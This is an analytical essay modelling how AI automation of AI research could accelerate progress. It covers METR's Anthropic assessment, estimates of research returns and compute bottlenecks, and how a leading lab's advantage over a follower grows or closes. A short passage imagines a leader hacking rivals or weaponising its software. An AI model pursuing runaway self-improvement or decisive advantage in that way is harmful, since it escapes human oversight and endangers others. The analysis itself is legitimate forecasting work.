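Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note that some colleagues disagree with, METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates how much this might speed up research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work can substitute for each other to a moderate degree, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Research also depends on compute, which AI assistance does not increase. If progress rises with researcher output to the power of 0.55, as one estimate suggests, research becomes about 1.8 times as fast overall.

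The same figure is evidence against the strict form of Amdahl's law. If every piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, a lab where coding took half the time could at most double its code output, however fast the coding became. An eightfold rise means either that researchers can make some use of extra code or that much of it has little value. Kwa thinks both are plausible. In an early-2025 experiment, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa corrects for this and for AI speeding up unimportant code the most, which lowers the estimated multiplier on researcher output to around 2.

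Surveys of staff are harder to interpret. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They reported larger gains in speed, with a median of 3 times, which suggests that they spent some of the saved time on less important tasks. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the early-2025 experiment, in which developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster but were actually about 20% slower.

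Controlled experiments now probably underestimate how much AI speeds up developers. In a later METR study, 30% to 50% of developers said they withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI (METR, 2026). The study therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most.

In March 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that AI had increased their own productivity by a median factor of 4. In April, the company wrote that AI was still "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress. Both could be true, because individual output and company progress are different quantities. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that a third party survey employees who understand exactly how definitions of productivity differ.

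The most direct measurement so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's researchers interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data, including benchmark scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

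The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate was about 1.7 before it included the latest internal models (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much it adds.

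A research speedup compares a lab's pace with what its people would achieve without AI. The doubled pace compares Anthropic with its own past, so it does not imply a speedup of 2. METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. If so, the pace without that contribution would be 1.2 times the old one, and the speedup would be 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7, not counting any help AI already gave before October 2025. This is close to Kwa's figure, but both are too uncertain for the agreement to mean much.

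Software progress may have sped up by more than the index did, because scores rise with training compute as well as with better software, and METR is confident that faster compute growth does not explain the acceleration. For example, if compute had supplied half of the earlier gains and kept growing at the same rate, the rate of software progress would have had to triple for the overall rate to double.

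In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) contrasts this result with how fast the staff felt they were working. In informal polls in October, employees said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the company's acceleration. A person who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run, and the experiment may find nothing.

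### Comparing two labs

None of these figures compares the research speedup of two labs. METR studied only Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models, but this is a pooled trend that does not show how fast any one rival is moving. OpenAI publishes a different statistic. Its research organisation logs 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Nobody has a way to convert that into merged code or index points.

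A common list of research tasks would help, because the share of work left to people largely determines the maximum speedup. Epoch AI has drafted a list of over sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each. Anthropic has rated 378 categories of its own work but, as Tadepalli points out, published only the totals. TasteVal runs different developers' models on identical tasks, but it tests released models, and a lab may be using a better one internally.

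Without data from a second lab, one can assume that the follower's speedup at any time equals the leader's speedup some time earlier. According to Kwa, code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa's method converts these figures into overall speedups of about 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8. If the follower was exactly one quarter behind, the leader's speedup would have been about 26% higher than the follower's in early 2026 and about 9% higher by the middle of the year. Harder problems at the leader would have offset some or all of that advantage.

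## Diminishing returns to software research and the estimates of r

In the two-lab model, the capability gap widens after full automation if r is above 1 and narrows if r is below 1. No lab has fully automated its research, so every published estimate of r is based on years when people did most of the work.

Researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicate text from web training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. A lab can make each improvement only once, and r depends on how much more effort the later ones take.

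### How researchers estimate r

An estimate of r needs an output series, which tracks how much better the software has become, and an input series, which tracks how much research went into it. If both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of the output divided by the growth rate of the input. For example, if the software becomes twice as good every nine months and the research workforce doubles every twelve, r is 12/9, or about 1.3.

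Researchers usually measure the output of software research by training efficiency, which is how much less compute later models need to reach a given level of performance. Forethought's 2025 paper on the software intelligence explosion, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, cites an OpenAI finding that the compute needed to train an image recognition system fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, Epoch AI estimated a doubling about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval from five to 14 months.

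Estimates usually measure research input by counting the researchers in the field or the people who publish papers in it. Cunningham and colleagues prefer a combined measure, which averages the growth rates of human staff, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, weighting each by its share of research spending. The weights rest on the assumption that labs minimise their costs, and so spend more on the inputs that contribute more.

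With yearly data, researchers can also fit the whole research equation and estimate λ and β separately. This is harder, because any pair of values with the right ratio fits two series that grow steadily. The data therefore constrain r more tightly than λ − β, the strength of the feedback, which determines how fast a gap widens or narrows.

### The published estimates

Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several kinds of software. Epoch AI produced all but the last one in this table:

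| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI, and the 90% range for its r is 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for algorithms in general is much rougher. It divides the 28% annual improvement in the median algorithm for large problems by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of about 4.

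Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. Most of the figures cover only training methods, but fine-tuning, scaffolding and faster ways of running a model multiply the gains from better training, which could raise r by up to a factor of two. Efficiency measures also miss much of the value of new capabilities, which could double r again. With these additions, their best guess is 1 to 4. They then reduce it to between 0.5 and 2, because the estimates come from years when compute grew fast, whereas a software intelligence explosion would happen with a fixed amount. The lower values apply if progress needs large experiments, and the higher ones if improvements that need little compute, such as better prompting, can produce large gains.

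None of these adjustments is a measurement, and whether r could be below 1 depends on the last one. In later work with Houlden, Davidson used a median r of 1.2.

The newest estimates of r, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, have central values from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research, according to Chan and colleagues. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, so only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

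Chan and colleagues average the three areas to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling of software then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, when larger teams usually duplicate more work. With the same r but a λ of 0.3, Davidson and Houlden's median, each doubling would take 94% as long as the last. The tenfold speedup would then take about six years and nearly 40 doublings, and software might well reach its limits before that. An r of 1.4 could therefore mean that the gap widens very fast or hardly at all.

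### What could bias the estimates

The choice of output series can by itself move r from one side of 1 to the other. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of yearly software progress, and assume for their own calculation that research effort has tripled each year. Dividing each estimate by that same growth in effort gives:

| Measure of software progress | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
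| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold figure, which puts the return to research at about 1. Their measure of effort includes compute, so this is the return to increasing all inputs together. The return to adding researchers alone would be lower.

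Chan and colleagues conclude that estimates of r from the period when compute was growing are too high for a lab with fixed compute. Many methods, like the transformer, help mainly at large scale, and the labs' stock of chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Each increase in scale made new methods usable, including some that were easy to find. If compute stops growing, this supply of easy discoveries ends. The size of the overestimate depends on how many improvements work at any scale. Forethought's examples are fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding, which generally don't need much compute.

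The input series has gaps too. Ho and Whitfill count the researchers who publish in each area, but language models use ideas from computer vision, and company labs use ideas from universities and from each other. Leaving researchers out doesn't change the estimate of r if their numbers grow as fast as the count. But suppose software and the count both triple every year, so that r appears to be 1. If the full set of contributors only doubles each year, the true value is about 1.6. A count that is too broad can also cause an error in either direction.

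Estimates of r are also uncertain because they use data on human researchers to predict what AI researchers will achieve. Most estimates measure how much compute a lab needs to train a model, but the number of automated researchers depends on how much compute it needs to run one. Nobody knows whether research yields similar returns on both. The average quality of human researchers may also have changed as the field grew. If newcomers were less productive, research effort grew more slowly than headcount, and the true r is higher than estimated.

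The two-lab model requires a value of r for a single lab, but most of these estimates are for a whole field. Suppose a lab has done a quarter of all the research relevant to its software and can use the other three quarters freely. If it doubles its own cumulative effort, the total rises by 25%, which is about a third of a doubling. With a field-wide r of 1.4, the lab's software then doubles 0.45 times, rather than the 1.4 times it would if the total had doubled. This lab's feedback loop is therefore much weaker than the field's. The field-wide value becomes more accurate for the lab only when its automated workforce is so large that everyone else's research adds little to the total.

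### When experiments are the bottleneck

So far research effort has mostly meant labour. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and automation does not provide more of it. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and experiment compute. (Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 was for a different pair of inputs, the tasks that AI does and those left to people.)

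Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs in a standard formula from economics:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. F replaces L in the research equation. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

Suppose compute is fixed and γ is two thirds. If K, L and F all start at 1, extra labour has these effects:

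| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 3.2 | about 170 |

If σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 1.5, and a million automated researchers would get hardly more done than ten. If σ is above 1, careful thought can replace experiments almost without limit, for instance by picking out the few worth running.

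Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for an explosion in each case. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies and r must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so r must exceed 1/(1 − γ). With γ at two thirds, r must exceed 3, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If σ is below 1, no positive β allows an explosion. Research would have to get easier as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

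To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A lab that could easily replace researchers with compute would have responded by buying far more compute per employee. They therefore measured how strongly the ratio of research compute to staff rises with the ratio of wages to compute prices.

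In the first specification, K is the amount of research compute. The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

The second specification assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the lab's best model. The relevant input is then the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its main training runs. Compute became cheaper, but training runs grew so much that each experiment became more expensive, even compared with wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they could not replace the experiments with extra researchers. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra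 researchers add nothing without extra frontier-sized experiments.

The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they used one press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same lab and year in which experiments took about nine times as much compute as final training runs. A wrong ratio would have little effect on Whitfill and Wu's results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

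The assumption is especially damaging to the second specification. It fixes the number of frontier experiments at one third for all labs and years, so the regression estimates the effect of an input that never varies. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. Both also co-wrote Cunningham's paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

The dispute is about whether experiments must grow as frontier models improve. Forethought argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher could run experiments of that size. But better algorithms make the lab's main training runs more efficient by the same factor. If labs use the gain to build more capable models and need to test ideas close to that new frontier, they can run no more useful experiments than before.

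Forethought's other reply is that small experiments can predict large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this ability multiplies the number of useful experiments by a thousand, but a constant multiplier does not change the condition for an explosion. For acceleration to continue, researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting from small experiments. Automated researchers might keep improving in this way, and they might also catch errors before a run starts and stop runs as soon as the result is clear.

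σ determines how much one lab's advantage in models is worth compared with another's advantage in chips. Suppose one lab has half the experiment compute of the other, and γ is again two thirds. If σ is 2.58, the lab with less compute can match the other's research effort with 2.4 times as much labour, which a better model could easily supply. If σ is 1, it needs four times as much, and if σ is 0.5, no amount of labour is enough.

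When the labs have equal chips, a compute bottleneck removes the leader's main advantage. The earlier example, with r at 1.2 and λ at 1, assumed that labour alone drives progress, and the leader's software was 15 times as good as the follower's twelve months after the leader automated. If σ is 1 and everything else stays the same, the ratio is only 1.4. If experiment compute already limits research at both labs when they automate, the ratio is 1.3, because the leader's better researchers no longer help and its remaining problems are still harder than the follower's. The follower remains three months behind in all these cases.

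### The sceptics' case

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Naam (2026) expects AI progress to be very rapid but not runaway. Naam argues that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

Naam uses Cunningham and colleagues' model but finds a much larger shortfall than they do. They estimate that research effort rises by about 9% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against the 15% needed, so the loop has to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

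A second method in the same paper can produce a gap as large as Naam's. Earlier research implies that one index point is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more copies of an AI researcher. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of its research budget that a lab spends on running these copies. If the share is a tenth, a point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, which is five to ten times too little. Labs publish almost nothing about the true share, but it is rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

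Full automation might not close this gap. If labs moved all their spending on human staff to AI researchers, and experiments still took two thirds of the budget, each point would add 5% to 10%. The loop would still be too weak, for the same reason that r has to exceed 3 when σ is 1. The calculation changes if labs can shift spending from experiments to AI researchers without losing much, or if better judgement makes each experiment more productive.

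Naam also argues that labs may need better AI just to maintain the present pace. If the return to research is 1, research effort must triple every year for software to triple every year. Labs have managed this so far by hiring people and buying chips at about that rate. If either slows down, AI labour will first have to make up the difference, and only the remainder can speed up progress.

Later evidence weakens another of Naam's arguments, that there are no signs of acceleration. Less than six weeks after the essay appeared, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't determine the value of r, because the pace can double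 while AI takes over a growing share of the work and then fall back once nothing is left to automate.

Those who think an explosion is possible mostly reply that the evidence is too weak to be confident either way. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration of their model "very loose". They listed several possible bottlenecks, including data and experiments, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. Noah Smith, the blogger who published Naam's essay, is agnostic and says the argument necessarily rests on many assumptions.

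Another reason not to read too much into an r above 1 is mathematical. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that progress can head towards infinity in finite time only if the time each trip around the feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero, and the standard research equation leaves this time out.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

More years of the same data would not fix these problems, because labour, compute and software would probably keep growing together. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs randomly assign different amounts of labour and experiment compute to research teams, then compare the teams' progress. If teams with more labour but the same compute made hardly any more progress, σ would be low.

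Such an experiment would take researchers and chips away from a lab's normal work. It would be easier to vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, and this would also test the kind of researcher that matters after automation. Easier still, a lab could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would be guesses, but they would come from people who make this trade-off in practice.

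Researchers could measure the same improvements on models of several sizes to find out how much software gains depend on scale. Chan and colleagues also want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, since those shares are direct inputs to the estimates of r. At least two labs would have to publish these figures before anyone could fit a model of the gap between them.

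### The range of r and what it means for the gap

For a lab with fixed compute, r could still plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2. The top of this range is Forethought's upper figure. The bottom is the lowest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, 1.2, divided by three to correct for fixed compute, assuming σ is 1 and labour has a weight of one third. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up a similar share of model development costs. If σ is below 1, the gap eventually narrows whatever the value of r.

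The table shows the leader's software level divided by the follower's at month 12. As before, the labs have equal chips and share no knowledge, the lead is three months, and software doubles every two months when a lab automates.

| r | λ = 1 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1.4 | infinite from month 10.1 | 4.5 |
| 2 | infinite from month 5.8 | 10 |

With λ at 1, the plausible values of r give results ranging from near equality to a gap that the equation cannot describe. With λ at 0.3, the ratio varies by a factor of about seven. These differences take time to appear. At month 3, the ratios in the second column would lie between 2.3 and 3.1, so rivals measuring the gap just after the follower automated could hardly tell an r of 0.4 from an r of 2.

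## Ceilings and delays that close the gap again

AI software can't improve without limit, so the gap between two labs can't keep growing as the research equation implies when r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden point out that no software will ever make a basic calculator think like a top expert. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several ceilings that labs might reach sooner. The best possible neural network may fall well short of the best possible algorithm, the training data may lack what a model needs to learn some skills, and flaws in the AI that starts an acceleration may stop it early.

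Amdahl's law can also set a ceiling, because AI may improve only part of the software. If training has two steps that each use half of the compute, making one of them 100 times as efficient doesn't quite double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new model designs.

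### Davidson and Houlden's ceiling

Davidson and Houlden build a ceiling into their model of a single lab. The model has three main parameters: the initial speedup from full automation, the value of r at that point, and the distance to the limits of software. The median speedup is 8, for a lab that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The value of r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The limits are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away.

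They estimate that distance by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations, while a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. AI training would therefore have to become about four orders of magnitude more efficient to match a person, or two to six given the uncertainty. They add another four to ten for gains beyond human efficiency, because people learn from little data, much of it irrelevant, with a learning algorithm that has to work in living tissue. These figures involve a lot of guesswork. The largest gain they found on record was about two orders of magnitude, for GPT-2.

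In the model, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles, and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings to the limit, and progress then starts to slow. The median estimate puts the limit 11 orders of magnitude away, so progress speeds up for slightly less than two orders of magnitude and slows down for the remaining nine or so.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with parameters drawn from their ranges. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. For the same amounts of progress in four months, the chances are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which came from both more chips and better software. They attribute half of that pace to software, so getting three years of progress from software alone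 takes six years' worth of software improvements at that pace. If AI takes over research gradually instead of all at once, the chance of more than ten years of progress in one year rises to about 32%, partly because that version of the model starts further from the limits and with a higher r.

### Two labs under one ceiling

Suppose two labs follow this path three months apart, with r at 1.2 and λ at 1 as in the earlier example, and software can improve a millionfold after automation and then no further. The leader reaches this limit in month 15.6, when its software is about 430 times as good as the follower's. Its software then stops improving, and the follower reaches the same limit exactly three months later. The ratio falls to about 100 after one month, 16 after two and 1 after three. In total, the leader is more than 100 times ahead for slightly less than two months.

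Under Davidson and Houlden's median settings, the ceiling takes effect more gradually. They count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software, so 11 orders of magnitude of training efficiency are about 73 software doublings. The table extends their model to two labs, one three months ahead of the other, and each gets the eightfold speedup on the day it automates.

| Months since the leader automated | Leader's r | Ratio of software levels | Ratio if r stayed at 1.2 |
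|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 520 | 660 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 900 | 16,000 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 38 | infinite from month 10.8 |
| 24 | 0.53 | 2.6 | |

The gap peaks between months 5 and 6 and has mostly closed after two years, although the leader is then only a little over halfway to the limit. The gap closes because progress has slowed so much that three months of progress add little.

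In this case, the leader is more than 100 times ahead for about eight months, well over twice its three-month lead. A gap can last longer than the lead if it covers only a small part of the distance to the ceiling. The leader reaches each new level exactly three months before the follower, so the gap in doublings, added up over time, cannot exceed three months multiplied by the number of doublings between the follower's level on the day the leader automates and the ceiling. A gap of at least half that number of doublings can therefore last at most six months. Faster acceleration makes the peak gap larger but briefer.

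All of this assumes that both labs face the same ceiling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the possibility that intelligence explosions end at different levels. If the follower's approach stalls at a lower level than the leader's, the gap stays open and the lead in months grows indefinitely.

### Training runs and other delays

The research equation also assumes that a lab can use each improvement immediately. In practice, the lab has to test the improvement, often train a new model with it, and then check and deploy that model.

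Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining slows an acceleration. Without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double six times, because the lab uses one doubling to make training twice as fast instead of to improve the model. The acceleration then takes only about 20% longer.

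This assumes that labs shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. If automation arrives suddenly, the delay is much longer. In one of Forethought's simulations, the pace doubles after every three doublings of software. Without retraining, the equation reaches infinity after 5 months. It takes 10 months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if it lasts 100 days. A lab could avoid some of this delay with improvements that need no new training run.

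*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that the time for one trip around the feedback loop probably has a minimum. If every trip improves the model by the same factor, progress speeds up until the lab reaches this minimum, continues as a fast exponential and finally levels off at a ceiling. Suppose the minimum is a month and each generation of models is four times as good as the last. At that pace, a follower three months behind is three generations behind, and the leader's software is 64 times as good. The ratio stays at 64 until the leader slows down near the ceiling.

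Adding automated researchers may not help either. Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that waiting and duplicated work, which already keep λ below 1, also cap the number of researchers a lab can use at any moment. If the tools for dividing up research improve as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, or automation raises the growth rate once and progress then stays exponential. In that last case, the gap between two labs would widen when they automate and then stay constant. Hardly anyone has measured how fast these tools improve. Trammell suggests giving the same research problem to increasingly large teams of AI agents and finding the point where extra agents add little.

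### Gain, hardness and delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts a ceiling and a delay into one model. The gain is how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises later research productivity. Only a share of it, called operational closure, gets through testing, training and deployment into the next model. The hardness is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. Together they give a reproduction number, similar to the one for an infectious disease:

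R = closure × gain / hardness

A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R is above 1, but its effect fades if R is below 1. Because Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, the product of closure and gain corresponds to λ and hardness corresponds to β, so R is the same quantity as r at a given moment. As capability nears the ceiling, hardness rises without limit and R falls towards zero.

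The delay doesn't affect whether R is above 1, but it limits how fast a small difference in capability can grow. If the delay is d months, the growth rate of the difference cannot exceed ln(R)/d a month, however fast the research itself goes.

We can apply this to the gap between two labs that follow the same path. With r at 1.2, λ at 1 and software doubling every two months, the log gap at first grows by 5.8% a month without a delay. With a six-month delay, which Burtsev uses in most scenarios, it grows by about 2% a month. Even unlimited research speed could raise that to only 3% a month, or about 20% per development cycle. To pull away, a lab therefore has to shorten its cycle as well as speed up its research. The formula holds only for small gaps and slowly changing conditions.

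In Burtsev's simulations, the time between artificial general intelligence and superintelligence depends heavily on the gain. Without feedback, artificial general intelligence arrives after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. With the strongest feedback, less than six months separate them, but R still falls back below 1 near the ceiling. Burtsev chose most of these values to illustrate the possibilities, and nobody has measured the gain, closure or hardness directly.

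The model also covers labs that learn from each other. Suppose each of two identical labs has an R of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.5 from the other lab's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have an R of 1.2 and can. The gap between them still shrinks, because each lab benefits from the other's improvements.

### When the peak could have lasting effects

A leader could use a temporary advantage to get something that the follower can't get by waiting. It might hack into the follower's systems to slow the follower's research, turn better software into weapons, or buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring a company more revenue, which pays for the compute to build even better models. If the leader ends up with twice as many chips as the follower, it has twice the effective compute even after both labs reach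 the same software ceiling.

A few months may not be enough for this. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* finds it plausible that AI will quickly leave human experts far behind once it automates AI research. But it questions the further claim that such systems could build radically new technologies within a couple of years, a claim that assumes technology is held back mainly by a lack of brilliant workers.

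The ceiling may also be too far away to help the follower in time. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that r might stay near its starting value until software is within one order of magnitude of the limit. With their other median settings, the leader would cover the first 10 of the 11 orders of magnitude to the limit in less than ten months. Its software would then be hundreds of billions of times as good as that of a follower three months behind. The gap would still close, but the follower would first have to get through those three months.

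More hardware could also raise the ceiling on effective compute. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could multiply effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, better chip technology by about 6, and greater chip production by about 5 (or 14 if industry could capture all the sun's energy). Extra chips might also allow further progress in software, since some methods work only at large scale. Burtsev expects that a new model design or training method could also raise the ceiling and start another period of acceleration. The lab that first gets the new chips or finds the new method would then pull ahead, whether or not it led before.

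## The follower's own research speed

A real follower usually has fewer chips than the leader, reaches each stage later, and may be able to rent the leader's models. We can add these differences to the research equation one at a time. The formulas and figures below are unpublished derivations from that equation, except where a named paper is credited.

### Less compute

Let κ (kappa) be the follower's pace divided by the leader's pace at the same software level. If the leader follows ds/dt = k · e^(c·s), the follower's equation is:

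ds/dt = κ · k · e^(c·s)

If the follower's research speed is a fraction κ of the leader's, the follower takes 1/κ times as long to make the same progress, so the lead grows even when measured in months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. Under that assumption, a follower with half the leader's research compute has a κ of about 0.71 and needs 17 months to make the progress the leader made in 12.

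If the lead was τ months when the follower automated, then t months after the leader automated, it is (1 − κ)t + κτ months. A three-month lead grows to 5.6 months by month 12. In the example with r = 1.2 and λ = 1, the leader's software is then 77 times as good as the follower's, compared with 15 times when the labs have equal chips.

Even with r below 1, the gap no longer closes. With r at 0.7, the ratio is 2.4 at month 3 and 2.3 at month 12, and it levels off at 2.2. At that ratio, the follower's easier problems exactly offset its smaller stock of chips. If the follower came any closer, it would again progress more slowly than the leader.

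κ depends on how strongly research speed responds to compute, which is uncertain. If chips only ran automated researchers and λ were 1, half the chips would mean half the pace, and 12 months of the leader's progress would take 24. With λ at 0.3, it would take about 15.

A follower with more research compute than the leader has a κ above 1 and eventually catches up. With twice the compute and a three-month lag, it catches up about 10 months after the leader automates. With only 20% more compute, it takes 34 months, but in the r = 1.2 example the leader's equation reaches infinity before then, in month 17.

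### Compute that grows with the calendar

So far both labs' chips have been fixed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so it doubled about every six months. Gan assumes the same rate. With a square-root return, the research speed that a lab's chips allow at a given software level doubles every 12 months. If γ (gamma) is the growth rate of that speed, the equation for both labs is:

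ds/dt = k · e^(γt) · e^(c·s)

We can separate it by moving everything that depends on the software level to the left and everything that depends on the date to the right:

e^(−c·s) ds = k · e^(γt) dt

Summing the left side between two software levels gives the work needed to move between them, which is the same for both labs. Summing the right side between two dates gives the work a lab can do in that time, and later months count for more because the lab has more chips. The follower does the same work in later months, so it needs less time, and its lag shrinks at roughly the rate γ. With these numbers, a three-month lag on the day the follower automates falls to 1.7 months by month 12 if r is 1 or less.

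Growing compute raises the progress rate and cuts the lag by the same factor, so the two effects cancel in the capability gap, G ≈ τ · g, and only e^(c·s) is left. The gap therefore still widens if r is above 1 and narrows if r is below 1. In the r = 1.2 example, the lag falls from 3 months at month 3 to 2.1 at month 9, while the ratio of software levels rises from 3.5 to 16. With fixed compute, the ratio at month 9 would be only 6.4. The extra chips make the acceleration arrive sooner, and the equation's solution now reaches infinity in month 12.

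Gan's replay identity for a lab that starts late is based on the same arithmetic. For two rivals, this arithmetic means a follower with a quarter of the leader's research compute can stay exactly a year behind. With half the compute, it can stay six months behind, as Gan also finds in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

If the follower starts at a different distance, its lag drifts towards the number of months its chip stock is behind the leader's. For a lab with half the compute, that is six months, because the leader had the same number of chips six months ago. The strength of the return to compute doesn't change this limit, since it affects κ and γ equally. But the drift is slow, and an explosion might end before the lag reaches the limit. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that a lab that halves its research compute finishes an 18-month path in 22.1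 months, compared with 25.5 months with fixed compute.

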